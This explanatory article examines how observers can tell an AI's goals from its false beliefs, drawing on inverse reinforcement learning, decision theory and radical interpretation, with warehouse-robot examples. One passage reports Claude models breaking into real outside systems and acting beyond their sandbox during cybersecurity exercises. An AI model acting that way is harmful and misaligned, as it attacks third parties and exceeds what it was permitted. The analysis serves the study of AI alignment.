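# Separating an AI's goals from its false beliefs

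## The problem of inferring goals from behavior

Inferring goals from behavior means working out what a person, animal or machine wants by looking at what it does. Economists do this when they infer preferences from purchases. In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning devoted to the problem, researchers try to recover a numerical description of an agent's goals from its actions. The main difficulty is that an agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals, and an observer usually can't see either. An odd action may come from an odd goal, or from an ordinary goal combined with a mistaken belief about the world.

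Take a delivery robot that comes to a fork in a warehouse corridor and turns left. The parcel depot is on the left and the charger is on the right. Perhaps the robot wants to reach the depot and knows where it is. Or perhaps it wants to reach the charger and wrongly believes that the charger is on the left, because somebody swapped the two labels on its map. Call the first robot the depot-seeker and the second the charger-seeker. Both turn left today, and both will turn left tomorrow if nobody touches the map. (Assume that the robot does not update its map on arrival. A charger-seeker that did would turn right the next time, and the observer would have an answer.)

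### Policies, beliefs and utilities

A *policy* is the rule for what an agent does in each situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it as a function from states of the environment to actions, where the choice of action may be partly random. The robot's policy includes turning left at this fork.

A *belief* is the probability an agent assigns to a state of the world or to an effect of its actions. Philosophers also call this a credence; someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. A *false belief* assigns high probability to something untrue. An agent's *world model* consists of all its beliefs about how its environment works, including what each action leads to. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines an AI's belief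 as any probabilistic statement that follows from that model, for example that a certain decision will bring about a certain event with probability 0.8. The model only has to match what the system does, and the paper makes no claim about the system's internal workings.

Wanting gets a number too. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. In machine learning the usual word is *reward function*, and the number goes to each step: $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in state $s'$. The agent's return over a whole path is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

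$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Beliefs and utilities meet in *expected utility*. If $P(s)$ is the probability the agent gives to the world being in state $s$, and $U(a,s)$ is the utility of what action $a$ would lead to in that state, then

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s}P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

and an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the action with the highest total. The $P$ in the formula is the agent's own. Nothing guarantees that it matches reality, and the charger-seeker's left turn is a perfectly good choice by the lights of its swapped map. Any numbers that fit the two stories put left ahead both times.

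Real agents do not always maximize anything, so Armstrong and Mindermann use a broader notion, the *planner*, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). A planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all of the agent's reasoning, biases and errors, and they list false beliefs among the human limits that an observer must account for. In these terms, the charger-seeker has an ordinary reward function and a planner with a bad map. Together they form a planner-reward pair, which is one complete explanation of the left turn.

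In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives a reason to distinguish beliefs from goals. An AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one whose goal is a war, even though both states concern the same event.

### Why more observation may not help

An observer who has seen the robot turn left at the fork only once can't rule out a slipped wheel or a random choice. A few hundred more trips would settle that, but not whether the robot wants the depot or the charger, because both explanations predict a left turn on every trip.

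A goal is *identifiable* if unlimited evidence of the allowed kind would fit only one candidate. When two candidate goals would lead to the same observations in every situation, no amount of data can separate them. To rule out a lack of data as the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows both the policy and the environment perfectly. This observer can already predict every action, so watching the agent adds no information, but they still can't determine what the agent wants.

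If the robot acts sensibly on its beliefs, its left turns rule out that it wants the charger and has a correct map, or that it wants the depot and has a swapped one. It could still want the depot and have a correct map, or want the charger and have a swapped one. Skalse and Abate call a reward function *partially identifiable* when several candidates remain compatible with the policy. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change the agent's order of preference, but changing the goal from the depot to the charger does.

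In everyday life, people get around this problem because they already know either the beliefs or the goals behind an action. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer predict the third. An animal's desires are mostly known (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover a great deal), so a biologist can infer its beliefs from its actions. With language models, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and observers have to infer both from actions alone.

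### Where the two robots part

An observer with the wrong explanation still makes correct predictions as long as the map stays the same. Once the map is corrected, the charger-seeker turns right while the depot-seeker still turns left. Skalse and Abate prove something similar about reward functions. Under the standard assumptions about how behavior relates to reward, the ambiguity is harmless if the inferred reward is used only in the environment it was inferred from, but they can't guarantee this if it is used in a new one.

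Uncertainty about an AI's beliefs causes the same problem even when the observer knows its goal. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B and has learned exactly what outcomes each produces in its current patients. It must then treat new patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed value. Two world models can agree on everything seen so far and still disagree about these new patients. In this example, one model predicts a success rate of 20 percent for A and 80 percent for B, while the other predicts 80 percent for A and 40 percent for B. The AI has the same goal in both cases, but its past behavior does not show which treatment it will choose.

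The right fix also depends on which explanation is true. Suppose the operators sent the robot to recharge and it keeps going to the depot. If it is the charger-seeker, they should correct its map, but if it is the depot-seeker, its map is already right and they have to change its goal. Using the wrong fix can be worse than doing nothing. If the operators leave the swapped map alone and penalize the charger-seeker for every left turn until it goes right, it may learn to go right by coming to want the depot, which its map shows on the right. It would then reach the charger until somebody corrected the map, after which it would head left to the depot, pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it.

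*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction for AI systems in general. It separates *mistakes*, where an AI causes harm without knowing that it will, from *misalignment*, where it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper's example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. To prevent mistakes, the paper recommends more capable AI, staged deployment, "shields" that verify the safety of each action, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, it relies on better oversight during training, backed by monitoring and access controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Of the remedies for mistakes, greater capability is the one that would backfire if the real problem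 were misalignment, because a more capable system is better at achieving a bad goal.

However, they count a model as misaligned if training has taught it to honestly believe that some harmful action is good. That looks a lot like a false belief, so their distinction does not exactly match the one between false beliefs and wrong goals.

A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI's behavior comes from its goals or its false beliefs. On July 30, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the exercises. On this first account, Claude attacked real targets because it mistakenly believed they were part of the exercise.

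By September Anthropic had changed its mind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it conceded that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its new diagnosis was biased reasoning and recklessness. For the worst incident, staff re-ran the model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through and changed the evidence it saw. At one of these points, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. The rate at which it went on to act outside its sandbox stayed about the same, at roughly 45 percent, though it should have fallen if a false belief were the model's only fault. But when a single line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not upload its malicious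 software by the original route in any run, which a model that simply did not care about real victims should still have done. Neither a false belief nor indifference to victims explains both results on its own. The 88 percent figure also measures only what the model wrote, which may differ from what it believed.

### Whether there is a fact to find

In the story of the two robots, the observer cannot see that the charger-seeker has a map with the charger on the left. But another robot might have been trained only to turn left at forks that look like this one, with nothing inside it that represents a charger or a depot. In that case, there may be no fact about whether it wants the depot or wants the charger and is wrong about where the charger is.

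Whether an observer can find out what an agent wants is a different question from whether there is a single fact to find, though the two are easily confused. The philosopher David Lewis kept them apart in his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*, which imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to derive what he believes, wants and means. Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" He used the interpreter to dramatize the question of what makes it true that Karl wants what he wants, not to propose a method for finding it out.

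W. V. O. Quine, another American philosopher, gave a negative answer for the related case of translation. He held that a sentence always has rival translations and that nothing objective in the world decides between them. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this implies there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct, a much stronger claim than saying translators cannot discover the right one.

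Even if no behavior could tell these goals apart, there could still be a fact about which one the system has, unless wanting something is nothing more than behaving in certain ways. Smith and colleagues come close to accepting this view of wanting. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts what it does. They add that if two sets of beliefs and goals predict the same behavior wherever it matters, there may be no "ground truth" about which one the system has. They give the example of a person who has left a keycard at home. We could say the person believes that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on a flat surface somewhere, but perhaps none of these is exactly what the person believes.

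Vagueness about whether a robot is after the depot or the charger is harder to accept than vagueness about which room the keycard is in. Smith and colleagues acknowledge a rival camp of philosophers, who hold that a belief requires some structure inside the agent that represents what it believes. If the same is true of goals, two robots could behave identically in every possible situation and still have different goals.

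If there is a fact about which goals and beliefs a system has, but it is hidden, better evidence is worth gathering. If there is no such fact, effort is better spent on predicting what the system will do in the situations that matter.

### What the observer may use

Both questions also depend on what counts as evidence. For the robot, an observer might have any of the following:

- Its actual behavior: the turns it has made so far and anything it has said. For a chatbot that only converses, Smith and colleagues point out, speaking and acting are hardly distinct, so there may be no deeds to check its words against.
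- Its behavior in every possible situation, which is to say its whole policy. This covers what the robot would do at a fork with a sign pointing to the charger. It does not obviously cover what the robot would do after an engineer had opened it up and edited the map, because that changes the agent and not just its situation.
- The evidence the agent has had. If the robot has driven past the charger on the right fifty times, a false belief about it becomes hard to credit, assuming that the robot learns from what it sees. Anthropic used evidence of this sort. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the computer outputs from the incident one at a time, judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1 percent of the time.
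- Its training history. Makers who rewarded a robot for reaching chargers have some reason to think that it wants to reach them. It is not a conclusive reason. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, and animals do not go about thinking of that.
- Its internal states, such as the map in its memory or, for a neural network, the learned weights and the activity they produce.

Philosophers have disagreed about what evidence an interpreter may use to infer beliefs and goals. Donald Davidson, to whom Lewis was replying, restricted the interpreter to behavior, while Lewis allowed every physical fact. For a neural network, Chalmers would allow its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. He notes that engineers can come close to having all the computational facts about an AI, whereas nobody has known a human brain in that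 detail. But engineers do not yet have a broad and reliable way to infer from those facts what the system believes and wants, and he expects developing one to take decades.

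## How a change in beliefs can be offset by a change in goals

An observer cannot separate a robot's probabilities from its utilities by looking only at its choices, even if the robot makes no mistakes in planning or movement and always maximizes expected utility. The proof takes one line of algebra.

Write $p(s)$ and $u(a,s)$ for the agent's probabilities and utilities. Choose any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are positive for exactly the same states, and multiply each utility by $p(s)/q(s)$. The $q$'s cancel:

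$$\sum_{s}q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(a,s)\right]=\sum_{s}p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

If an agent comes to think a state is half as likely, but also cares twice as much about what happens in that state, it will keep making the same choices, because every action has the same expected utility as before.

Two robots at the fork both want to charge, and neither gets any value from going to the side without the charger. Robot 1 assigns probability 0.8 to the charger being on the left and values charging at 1 on either side. Robot 2 assigns only probability 0.2 to the charger being on the left, but values charging at 4 on the left and 0.25 on the right.

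| | Probability that the charger is on the left | Value of charging on the left | Value of charging on the right | Expected utility of turning left | Expected utility of turning right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Robot 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both robots turn left. The charger in the warehouse is on the right, so Robot 1 has an ordinary goal and a false belief, while Robot 2 has a peculiar goal and a roughly correct belief. Probabilities other than 0.2 would also work. A robot that assigned a probability of 0.5 to the charger being on the left would match both robots if its values for left and right were 1.6 and 0.4.

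In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) describes a slightly more general form of the exchange between beliefs and goals, which also lets a different constant be added to the utilities in each state. Such a constant changes the expected utility of every action by the same amount, so it can't affect which action the agent chooses. Even a complete record of the agent's preferences among all possible options would not determine its beliefs.

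For Robot 2 to keep making the same choices as Robot 1 whatever they are offered, its odd weighting has to apply to everything it values, not just charging. A can of oil, for example, must also matter four times as much to it if the charger is on the left, and a quarter as much if the charger is on the right. Most people would guess that they were watching Robot 1, because Robot 2's values are so strange. They may well be right, but their guess rests on charity or a preference for simple explanations, not on anything in the robots' choices.

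### Why learning does not break the tie

New evidence may not reveal the difference, even though the robots start from such different beliefs. Suppose each has a sensor that reports "right" with probability 0.1 if the charger is on the left and 0.9 if it is on the right. Both sensors report "right", and the robots update by Bayes' rule.

Robot 1's probability for the left falls from 0.8 to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Turning left is now worth 0.31 to it and turning right 0.69, so it turns right. Robot 2's probability for the left falls from 0.2 to about 0.03. Turning left is worth 0.11 to it and turning right 0.24, so it turns right too. The two robots' expected utilities differ, but in both cases left and right stand in the ratio 4 to 9. Writing $\ell(e\mid s)$ for the probability of evidence $e$ in state $s$, the expected utility of an action after the evidence is

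$$EU(a\mid e)=\frac{\sum_{s}p(s)\,\ell(e\mid s)\,u(a,s)}{\sum_{s}p(s)\,\ell(e\mid s)}$$

The exchange leaves the numerator unchanged. The denominator changes from 0.26 for Robot 1 to 0.74 for Robot 2, but each robot divides the values of both its options by the same number, so this doesn't affect which option it prefers. If the robots agree about how reliable the sensor is, they would make the same turn after every reading, even as a thousand readings brought both close to certainty about where the charger is.

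Watching whether a robot will trade oil for a sensor reading doesn't distinguish the two robots either. A robot that follows the sensor's report reaches the charger nine times in ten, whichever side the charger is on, which raises expected utility from 0.8 to 0.9 for Robot 1. For Robot 2, expected utility with the sensor is 0.2 × 0.9 × 4 plus 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.25, which is also 0.9, so both would give up the same amount of oil for a reading.

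The robots do disagree about what the sensor is likely to report. Before the reading, Robot 1 expected "right" with probability 0.26 and Robot 2 with probability 0.74. But neither robot's turns show what it expected.

### How Ramsey and Savage obtained unique probabilities

Economists nevertheless infer beliefs from bets, and two well-known theorems seem to justify doing so. The earlier one comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who sketched a way to measure both beliefs and utilities in "Truth and Probability", an essay published after he died in 1930. *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) reconstructs his method.

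Ramsey begins by looking for a proposition P to which the agent gives probability one half. The agent chooses between two bets with the same two prizes, one better than the other. The first bet gives the better prize if P is true and the worse one if P is false, and the second does the reverse. If the agent is indifferent between the bets, it must give P probability one half, because otherwise it would prefer the bet that gives the better prize in the likelier case.

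With P in hand, he can compare differences in utility. An agent that is indifferent between "$w_1$ if P, otherwise $w_4$" and "$w_2$ if P, otherwise $w_3$" must regard the step from $w_2$ to $w_1$ as equal to the step from $w_4$ to $w_3$, because the two halves cancel. Enough of these comparisons give a scale of utility with only its zero and its unit left to choose. To find the probability of any other proposition Q, the experimenter looks for a sure prize $w$ that the agent likes exactly as much as "$w_1$ if Q, otherwise $w_2$", and computes

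$$p(Q)=\frac{u(w)-u(w_2)}{u(w_1)-u(w_2)}$$

Ramsey saw that this goes wrong if the agent cares whether P is true. He therefore assumed that there are *ethically neutral* propositions, whose truth or falsity does not matter to the agent. The location of the charger is not neutral for Robot 2. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that the swap test cannot detect whether a proposition is neutral. Indifference to the swap fits a probability of one half, but it also fits a probability of one third if every prize is worth twice as much to the agent when P is true. We can therefore infer a probability of one half only if we already know that P is neutral, and Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem is already solved.

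Elliott thinks there are good reasons to doubt that any ethically neutral propositions exist, and proves new theorems in Ramsey's style that don't need them. Ramsey's method also has a practical problem. He imagined a subject who had been convinced that the experimenter had "the power of the Almighty" and could hand out whole courses of the world as prizes, but coming to believe this would change many of the beliefs being measured.

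The statistician Leonard Savage based his 1954 theorem on preferences among *acts*, where an act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. If an agent would rather win a prize if event E happens than win it if event F happens, Savage infers that the agent thinks E is more likely. Two of his postulates support this inference. One requires the agent to rank consequences in the same order whichever event has happened, except for events where the agent doesn't care which consequence it would get. The other requires the agent to prefer betting on the same event when the prize changes. Together with his other postulates, these guarantee that the agent ranks acts by expected utility, for some probability function and some utility function. The probability function is unique, and so is the utility function, apart from its zero and unit.

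Savage's probabilities are unique only under the further assumption that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which the agent receives it. He writes utility as $u(x)$, a function of the consequence $x$ alone, and only one set of probabilities fits the agent's preferences with a utility of that form. If utility can also depend on the state $s$, written $u(x,s)$, a change in the probabilities can again be offset by a change in the utility.

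Robot 2 can satisfy all of Savage's postulates. In each state it ranks a full charge above a half charge, and it prefers to bet on the left whatever the stake. Savage's method would give a probability of 0.8 from its bets, as it would for Robot 1. An observer can check that a robot *ranks* prizes in the same order in every state. But the method also requires each prize to be worth the same *amount* to the robot in every state, and no choice can show whether this is true.

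### Outcomes whose value depends on the state

The literature calls this the problem of state-dependent utility. The standard example comes from letters between the game theorist Robert Aumann and Savage. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone wants to infer from his bets how likely he thinks it is to succeed. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, works through four ways in which her death might change how he values money.

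Suppose he would become cautious if she died, so that the utility of $x$ dollars would drop from $x$ to $\sqrt{x}$. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving the operation. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives than on her death. With $9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death. Or suppose her death would make him ascetic, so that he would prefer less money to more. Then he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death. Each of these reactions violates one of Savage's postulates, so the observer at least gets a warning.

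The other two cases give no warning of the error. If Mr. Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that no sum of money would matter to him, he never gains anything by betting on it, and someone using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks her death is impossible. If he would instead be downhearted and enjoy every dollar half as much after her death, he seems to give the operation a two-thirds chance of success when he really gives it one half. The downhearted husband is in the same position as Robot 2.

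Savage replied that the prizes had been badly described. He said the consequence should be "$50 and she has survived" rather than "$50", because once each consequence includes the state, its value can no longer vary with the state. However, his theorem needs acts that assign any consequence to any state, so Mr. Smith would have to say how much he likes an act that pays "$50 and she has survived" even if she dies. Savage wrote to Aumann, "The problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

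In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane took this difficulty further with an example about currencies. Suppose that one unit of currency B will buy one unit of currency A if some event happens, and two units if it does not. If an agent's bets in A imply even odds on the event, its bets in B imply a probability of one third. Savage's premise can hold for either currency, but not for both, and the bets don't show which currency has the constant value. Karni and Schmeidler accept that consequence in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*. Working in Savage's framework, they let utility depend on the event, obtain probabilities that are not unique, and then give an economic reason for choosing one.

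As with the swapped map, an observer who only wants to predict more choices of the same kind can ignore the ambiguity, because those predictions require only the product of probability and utility in each state, which is the same for both robots. The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to know what the chooser believes. Psychologists report, for instance, that people overestimate the chances of outcomes they like. Tsakas warns that part of this effect could be measurement error, because a person with accurate beliefs who values money more when things go well will also bet too heavily on things going well. The draft paper *realism and representations in decision theory* likewise argues that two descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

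### What could break the tie

A change in the beliefs attributed to an AI can be offset by a change in the goals attributed to it only if the observer doesn't already know either one. Bellot and colleagues rule this out by letting their observer see utility values along with the AI's decisions. An observer who doesn't know the utilities needs some other kind of evidence to tell the AI's goals from its beliefs.

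One way to learn an agent's beliefs is to ask. The decision theorist Robert Nau holds that a person's true probabilities are basic facts about them, which others can learn only from unsupported verbal reports. Economists usually prefer to pay for accuracy. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a subject states a probability and receives a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared error. The rule is meant to make honest reports the most rewarding, but Tsakas shows that it fails when the value of the payment depends on the state. If Robot 2 is rewarded with battery charge, it maximizes its expected utility by reporting 0.8, although it believes 0.2, so it gives the same answer as Robot 1.

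In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed using choices in hypothetical scenarios to separate an agent's utilities from its beliefs. The experimenter specifies the probabilities and asks what the agent would choose if it accepted them. If both robots were told to treat the charger as equally likely to be on either side, Robot 1 would have no preference between left and right. Robot 2 would go left, because finding the charger there is worth 2 to it and finding it on the right is worth only 0.125. Since the probabilities are fixed, these answers depend only on the robot's utilities. Dividing those utilities out of its real choices leaves its real beliefs.

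The method would correctly measure the beliefs of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. For the devastated husband, it can at least establish that his indifference comes from grief rather than from certainty that his wife will live. However, these are no longer choices in the ordinary sense, because nobody can offer an agent an option that presupposes beliefs it doesn't have. The agent's hypothetical preferences may also differ from the ones that guide its actions.

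Jacques Drèze, a Belgian economist who worked on the problem from 1961, looked instead at agents that can influence which state comes about. Suppose the robots lose nothing by calling a forklift that moves the charger around until it is equally likely to be on either side. Robot 1 can then choose between two sets of probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2 without the forklift or 0.5 and 0.5 with it. To imitate the first set, Robot 2 needs probabilities of 0.8/4 = 0.2 and 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, which are valid. To imitate the second, it needs 0.5/4 = 0.125 and 0.5/0.25 = 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Given enough options, the two robots must choose differently in at least one case.

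Baccelli proves a general version, in which an agent facing $n$ states must be able to bring about $n$ linearly independent sets of probabilities. The proof also assumes that the value of an outcome in a given state does not depend on which act the agent chose. Without that assumption, Robot 2 could weight outcomes differently on forklift trips and ordinary trips, and a change in its beliefs could again be offset by a change in its goals within each kind of trip. Drèze's approach does not work for Mr. Smith because he has no influence over the operation.

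The same proof has an odd corollary. Some agents have several probability functions and judge each option by whichever makes it look worst. Such an agent also applies different probabilities to different options, so its choices can sometimes fix its beliefs even though it has no influence over the world. The fully rational expected-utility maximizer, with a single probability function, is the hardest case. (Whether the several functions measure belief alone, or belief mixed with caution, is another matter, as Baccelli concedes.)

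Tsakas's own method adds a second uncertain event, a *proxy*, whose overall probability the experimenter announces. In the paper's example, a woman's husband is paralyzed and joins a drug trial in which a coin toss decides whether he gets the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she presumably doesn't care which he got, so her bets on drug or placebo, given each outcome, are trustworthy. If they imply a probability of 0.8 that he had the drug if he recovers and 0.4 if he does not, and she knows that the overall probability is 0.5, then her probability that he recovers must be 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The joint probability of a placebo and a recovery is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 probability of a placebo gives 0.10, her belief about his recovery without the drug.

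This works because reweighting the states "recovered" and "paralyzed" changes the overall chance of the drug, which the coin toss has fixed, but not the odds of drug against placebo within either state. The observer still has to assume that she accepts the announced 50 percent. That assumption is safer for a coin toss than for an ordinary frequency, as the robots' sensor shows. When the charger is on the right, the sensor reports "right" 90 percent of the time, but Robot 1 expects this only 26 percent of the time. A robot that is wrong about the charger is usually wrong about the sensor too, so an observer who assumed it knew the true frequency would misread its beliefs.

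### The Jeffrey-Bolker theorem

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision*, drops Savage's division of the world into states, acts and consequences. In his theory they are all propositions, and each proposition has both a probability and a desirability. An agent prefers X to Y if it would rather learn that X is true. The desirability of "X or Y", when the two exclude each other, is the average of their desirabilities weighted by probability:

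$$des(X\vee Y)=\frac{P(X)\,des(X)+P(Y)\,des(Y)}{P(X)+P(Y)}$$

The theory treats "he has $50 and she has survived" as one proposition among others, so it doesn't require money to have the same value in every state. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) gives conditions that guarantee preferences of this kind can be represented by numerical probabilities and desirabilities. It must be possible to divide any proposition further, and preferences must be continuous. When X and Y are not ranked equally, "X or Y" must rank between them. Another condition, called impartiality, concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. The test starts with two incompatible propositions that the agent ranks equally, and joins each by "or" to a third that the agent ranks higher or lower. If the two combinations also rank equally, the original propositions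 must be equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition is used.

Even so, probability need not be unique. If $P$ and $des$ fit the agent's preferences, so do

$$P'(X)=P(X)\,[c\,des(X)+d],\qquad des'(X)=\frac{a\,des(X)+b}{c\,des(X)+d}$$

for any constants with $ad-bc>0$ that keep $c\,des(X)+d$ positive for every proposition and equal to 1 for a proposition that is certain. The formula on the right is a *fractional linear transformation*. Suppose a robot gives an even chance to charging today, with desirability 1 for charging and −1 for failing. Setting $a=d=1$, $b=0$ and $c=0.5$ turns this into a three-in-four chance of charging, with desirability 2/3 for success and −2 for failure. The new robot is more confident and has more to lose, and its preferences are the same.

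The probability function is again unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any nonzero $c$ would then make $c\,des(X)+d$ negative for some very good or very bad proposition, so $c$ must be zero and $P'$ equals $P$. *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes the same two cases geometrically. The probability function is unique when a certain cone of positive measures has one dimension, and the fractional linear transformations apply when it has two.

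Jeffrey's theory does distinguish Robot 1 from Robot 2. Robot 1 would be equally pleased to learn that it is charging on the left or on the right, while Robot 2 would much rather learn that it is on the left. But the robots' turns at a fork don't reveal a preference about where the charger is, because turning doesn't move the charger. The theorem assumes richer evidence than those turns provide. Its condition for uniqueness also won't often hold for an artificial agent. If the reward at each step has a maximum and a minimum, so does the agent's discounted return, which leaves some freedom to trade probability against desirability.

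## Charity and rationalization as rules for interpreting an agent

Different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain an agent's choices equally well, so an interpreter needs a further rule about what the agent is likely to believe and want. Philosophers developed several such rules while working on the harder problem of understanding a stranger whose language nobody can yet translate.

### Belief, desire and meaning as three unknowns

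The philosopher Donald Davidson set out this problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). Suppose the warehouse robot can print messages. At the fork it prints "CHARGER LEFT" and turns left, although the charger is on the right. This suggests a false belief only if the robot uses the word "CHARGER" as its makers do. If it prints the same word at every parcel depot it visits, it may use "CHARGER" to mean "depot" and correctly believe that a depot is on the left.

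In Davidson's example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome "yawl". Ketches and yawls are two-masted boats that differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" to mean what other people call a ketch.

What a speaker accepts as true depends on both their beliefs and the meanings of their words, but an interpreter sees only the combined result. Davidson called this a "vector of two forces" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*). The interpreter seems to need each factor to work out the other. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, he proposed holding one factor steady. The interpreter assumes that speakers believe what the interpreter would believe in their position, then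 works out what their words mean. If they call out "Gavagai!" when a rabbit is in view and at no other time, the interpreter assumes they believe a rabbit is there and concludes that "Gavagai!" means that a rabbit is there.

In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson compared this procedure with decision theory, where a choice reflects both belief and desire. Ramsey held belief steady by finding a proposition with a probability of one half, and could then measure desires. Davidson later combined the two problems in his "Unified Theory", which adds meaning to the decision theories of Ramsey and Jeffrey, according to Marcia Cavell's introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). Cavell adds that he came to regard desire as the most basic attitude in interpretation, and held that understanding someone requires shared values as well as shared beliefs.

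Philosophers call the assumption of shared belief the *principle of charity*. Davidson went further and argued that most of an agent's beliefs must be true. One of his reasons is that an agent can be mistaken about something only if it has true beliefs about related things. An interpreter who thinks the friend is wrong about the mast must already credit him with many true beliefs about boats and the sea, or the mistake would not be about a boat. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *conceptual schemes* describes his other reason, which is that the causes of a belief help determine what it is about. If only depots lead the robot to print "CHARGER", the message is about depots and is usually right.

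Neither argument shows that any particular belief is true. The charger-seeking robot's map may have hundreds of correct entries and still put the charger in the wrong place. Davidson also allowed an interpreter to ascribe a false belief when the speaker's history makes it more reasonable than the true one. He sometimes wrote as though an interpreter should maximize agreement with the speaker, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that misleading.

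### Lewis's two rules

David Lewis's 1974 paper has the same title as Davidson's but starts with far more evidence. The physical facts about Karl include all the light and sound that have ever reached him, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Lewis assumes that these facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires as far as anything does. He proposes six principles that connect these facts to Karl's mind and language. Four concern language, such as the principle that Karl's beliefs should be the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours. The other two are rationalization and charity.

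*Rationalization* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis states this in terms of expected utility. List the things Karl could do at a given moment, so that exactly one of them happens. If he does $b$, then the probabilities $P$ and utilities $U$ that the interpreter ascribes to him must satisfy

$$\sum_{s}P(s)\,U(b,s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s}P(s)\,U(b',s)\quad\text{for every alternative }b'$$

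In this formula, behavior means bodily movement. The evidence may include the path of Karl's fingers across a piece of paper, but not the fact that he signed a check, because calling the movement "signing" already ascribes an intention to him.

*Charity* requires Karl to believe and desire what he ought to. A crude version would give him the interpreter's own beliefs and desires wherever possible. Lewis prefers a version with two shared ingredients. One is an inductive method $M$, which turns a lifetime of evidence into beliefs. The other is a system of basic values $V$, which turns beliefs into particular desires. The same $M$ and $V$ must work for both parties:

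$$M(\text{our evidence})\approx\text{our beliefs},\qquad M(\text{Karl's evidence})\approx\text{Karl's beliefs}$$

$$V(\text{our beliefs})\approx\text{our desires},\qquad V(\text{Karl's beliefs})\approx\text{Karl's desires}$$

Under this version, Karl can have false beliefs and still be reasonable. If everyone he trusts has told him that a certain harmless berry is poisonous, charity requires the interpreter to ascribe that false belief to him, because the interpreter would have made the same mistake. The mistake also affects Karl's desires. He wants to keep the berries away from his children, whereas someone with the same basic values and better information would let them eat the berries. The relation is only approximate because upbringing can change a person's inductive method, such as whether he distrusts hasty generalizations, and his basic values, such as whether he enjoys raw eel, as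 well as his evidence.

Lewis also disagreed with Davidson about the order of interpretation. In his reconstruction of Davidson's method, the interpreter works out Karl's beliefs and meanings from what he says, and only then uses rationalization to work out his desires. Lewis thought this relied too much on language and neglected the evidence that Karl's other actions give about his beliefs. He preferred to work out beliefs and desires together, treating speech as one more kind of behavior, and to work out meanings last. For the warehouse robot, the interpreter would use its routes and the evidence it has to decide what it believes before deciding what "CHARGER" means.

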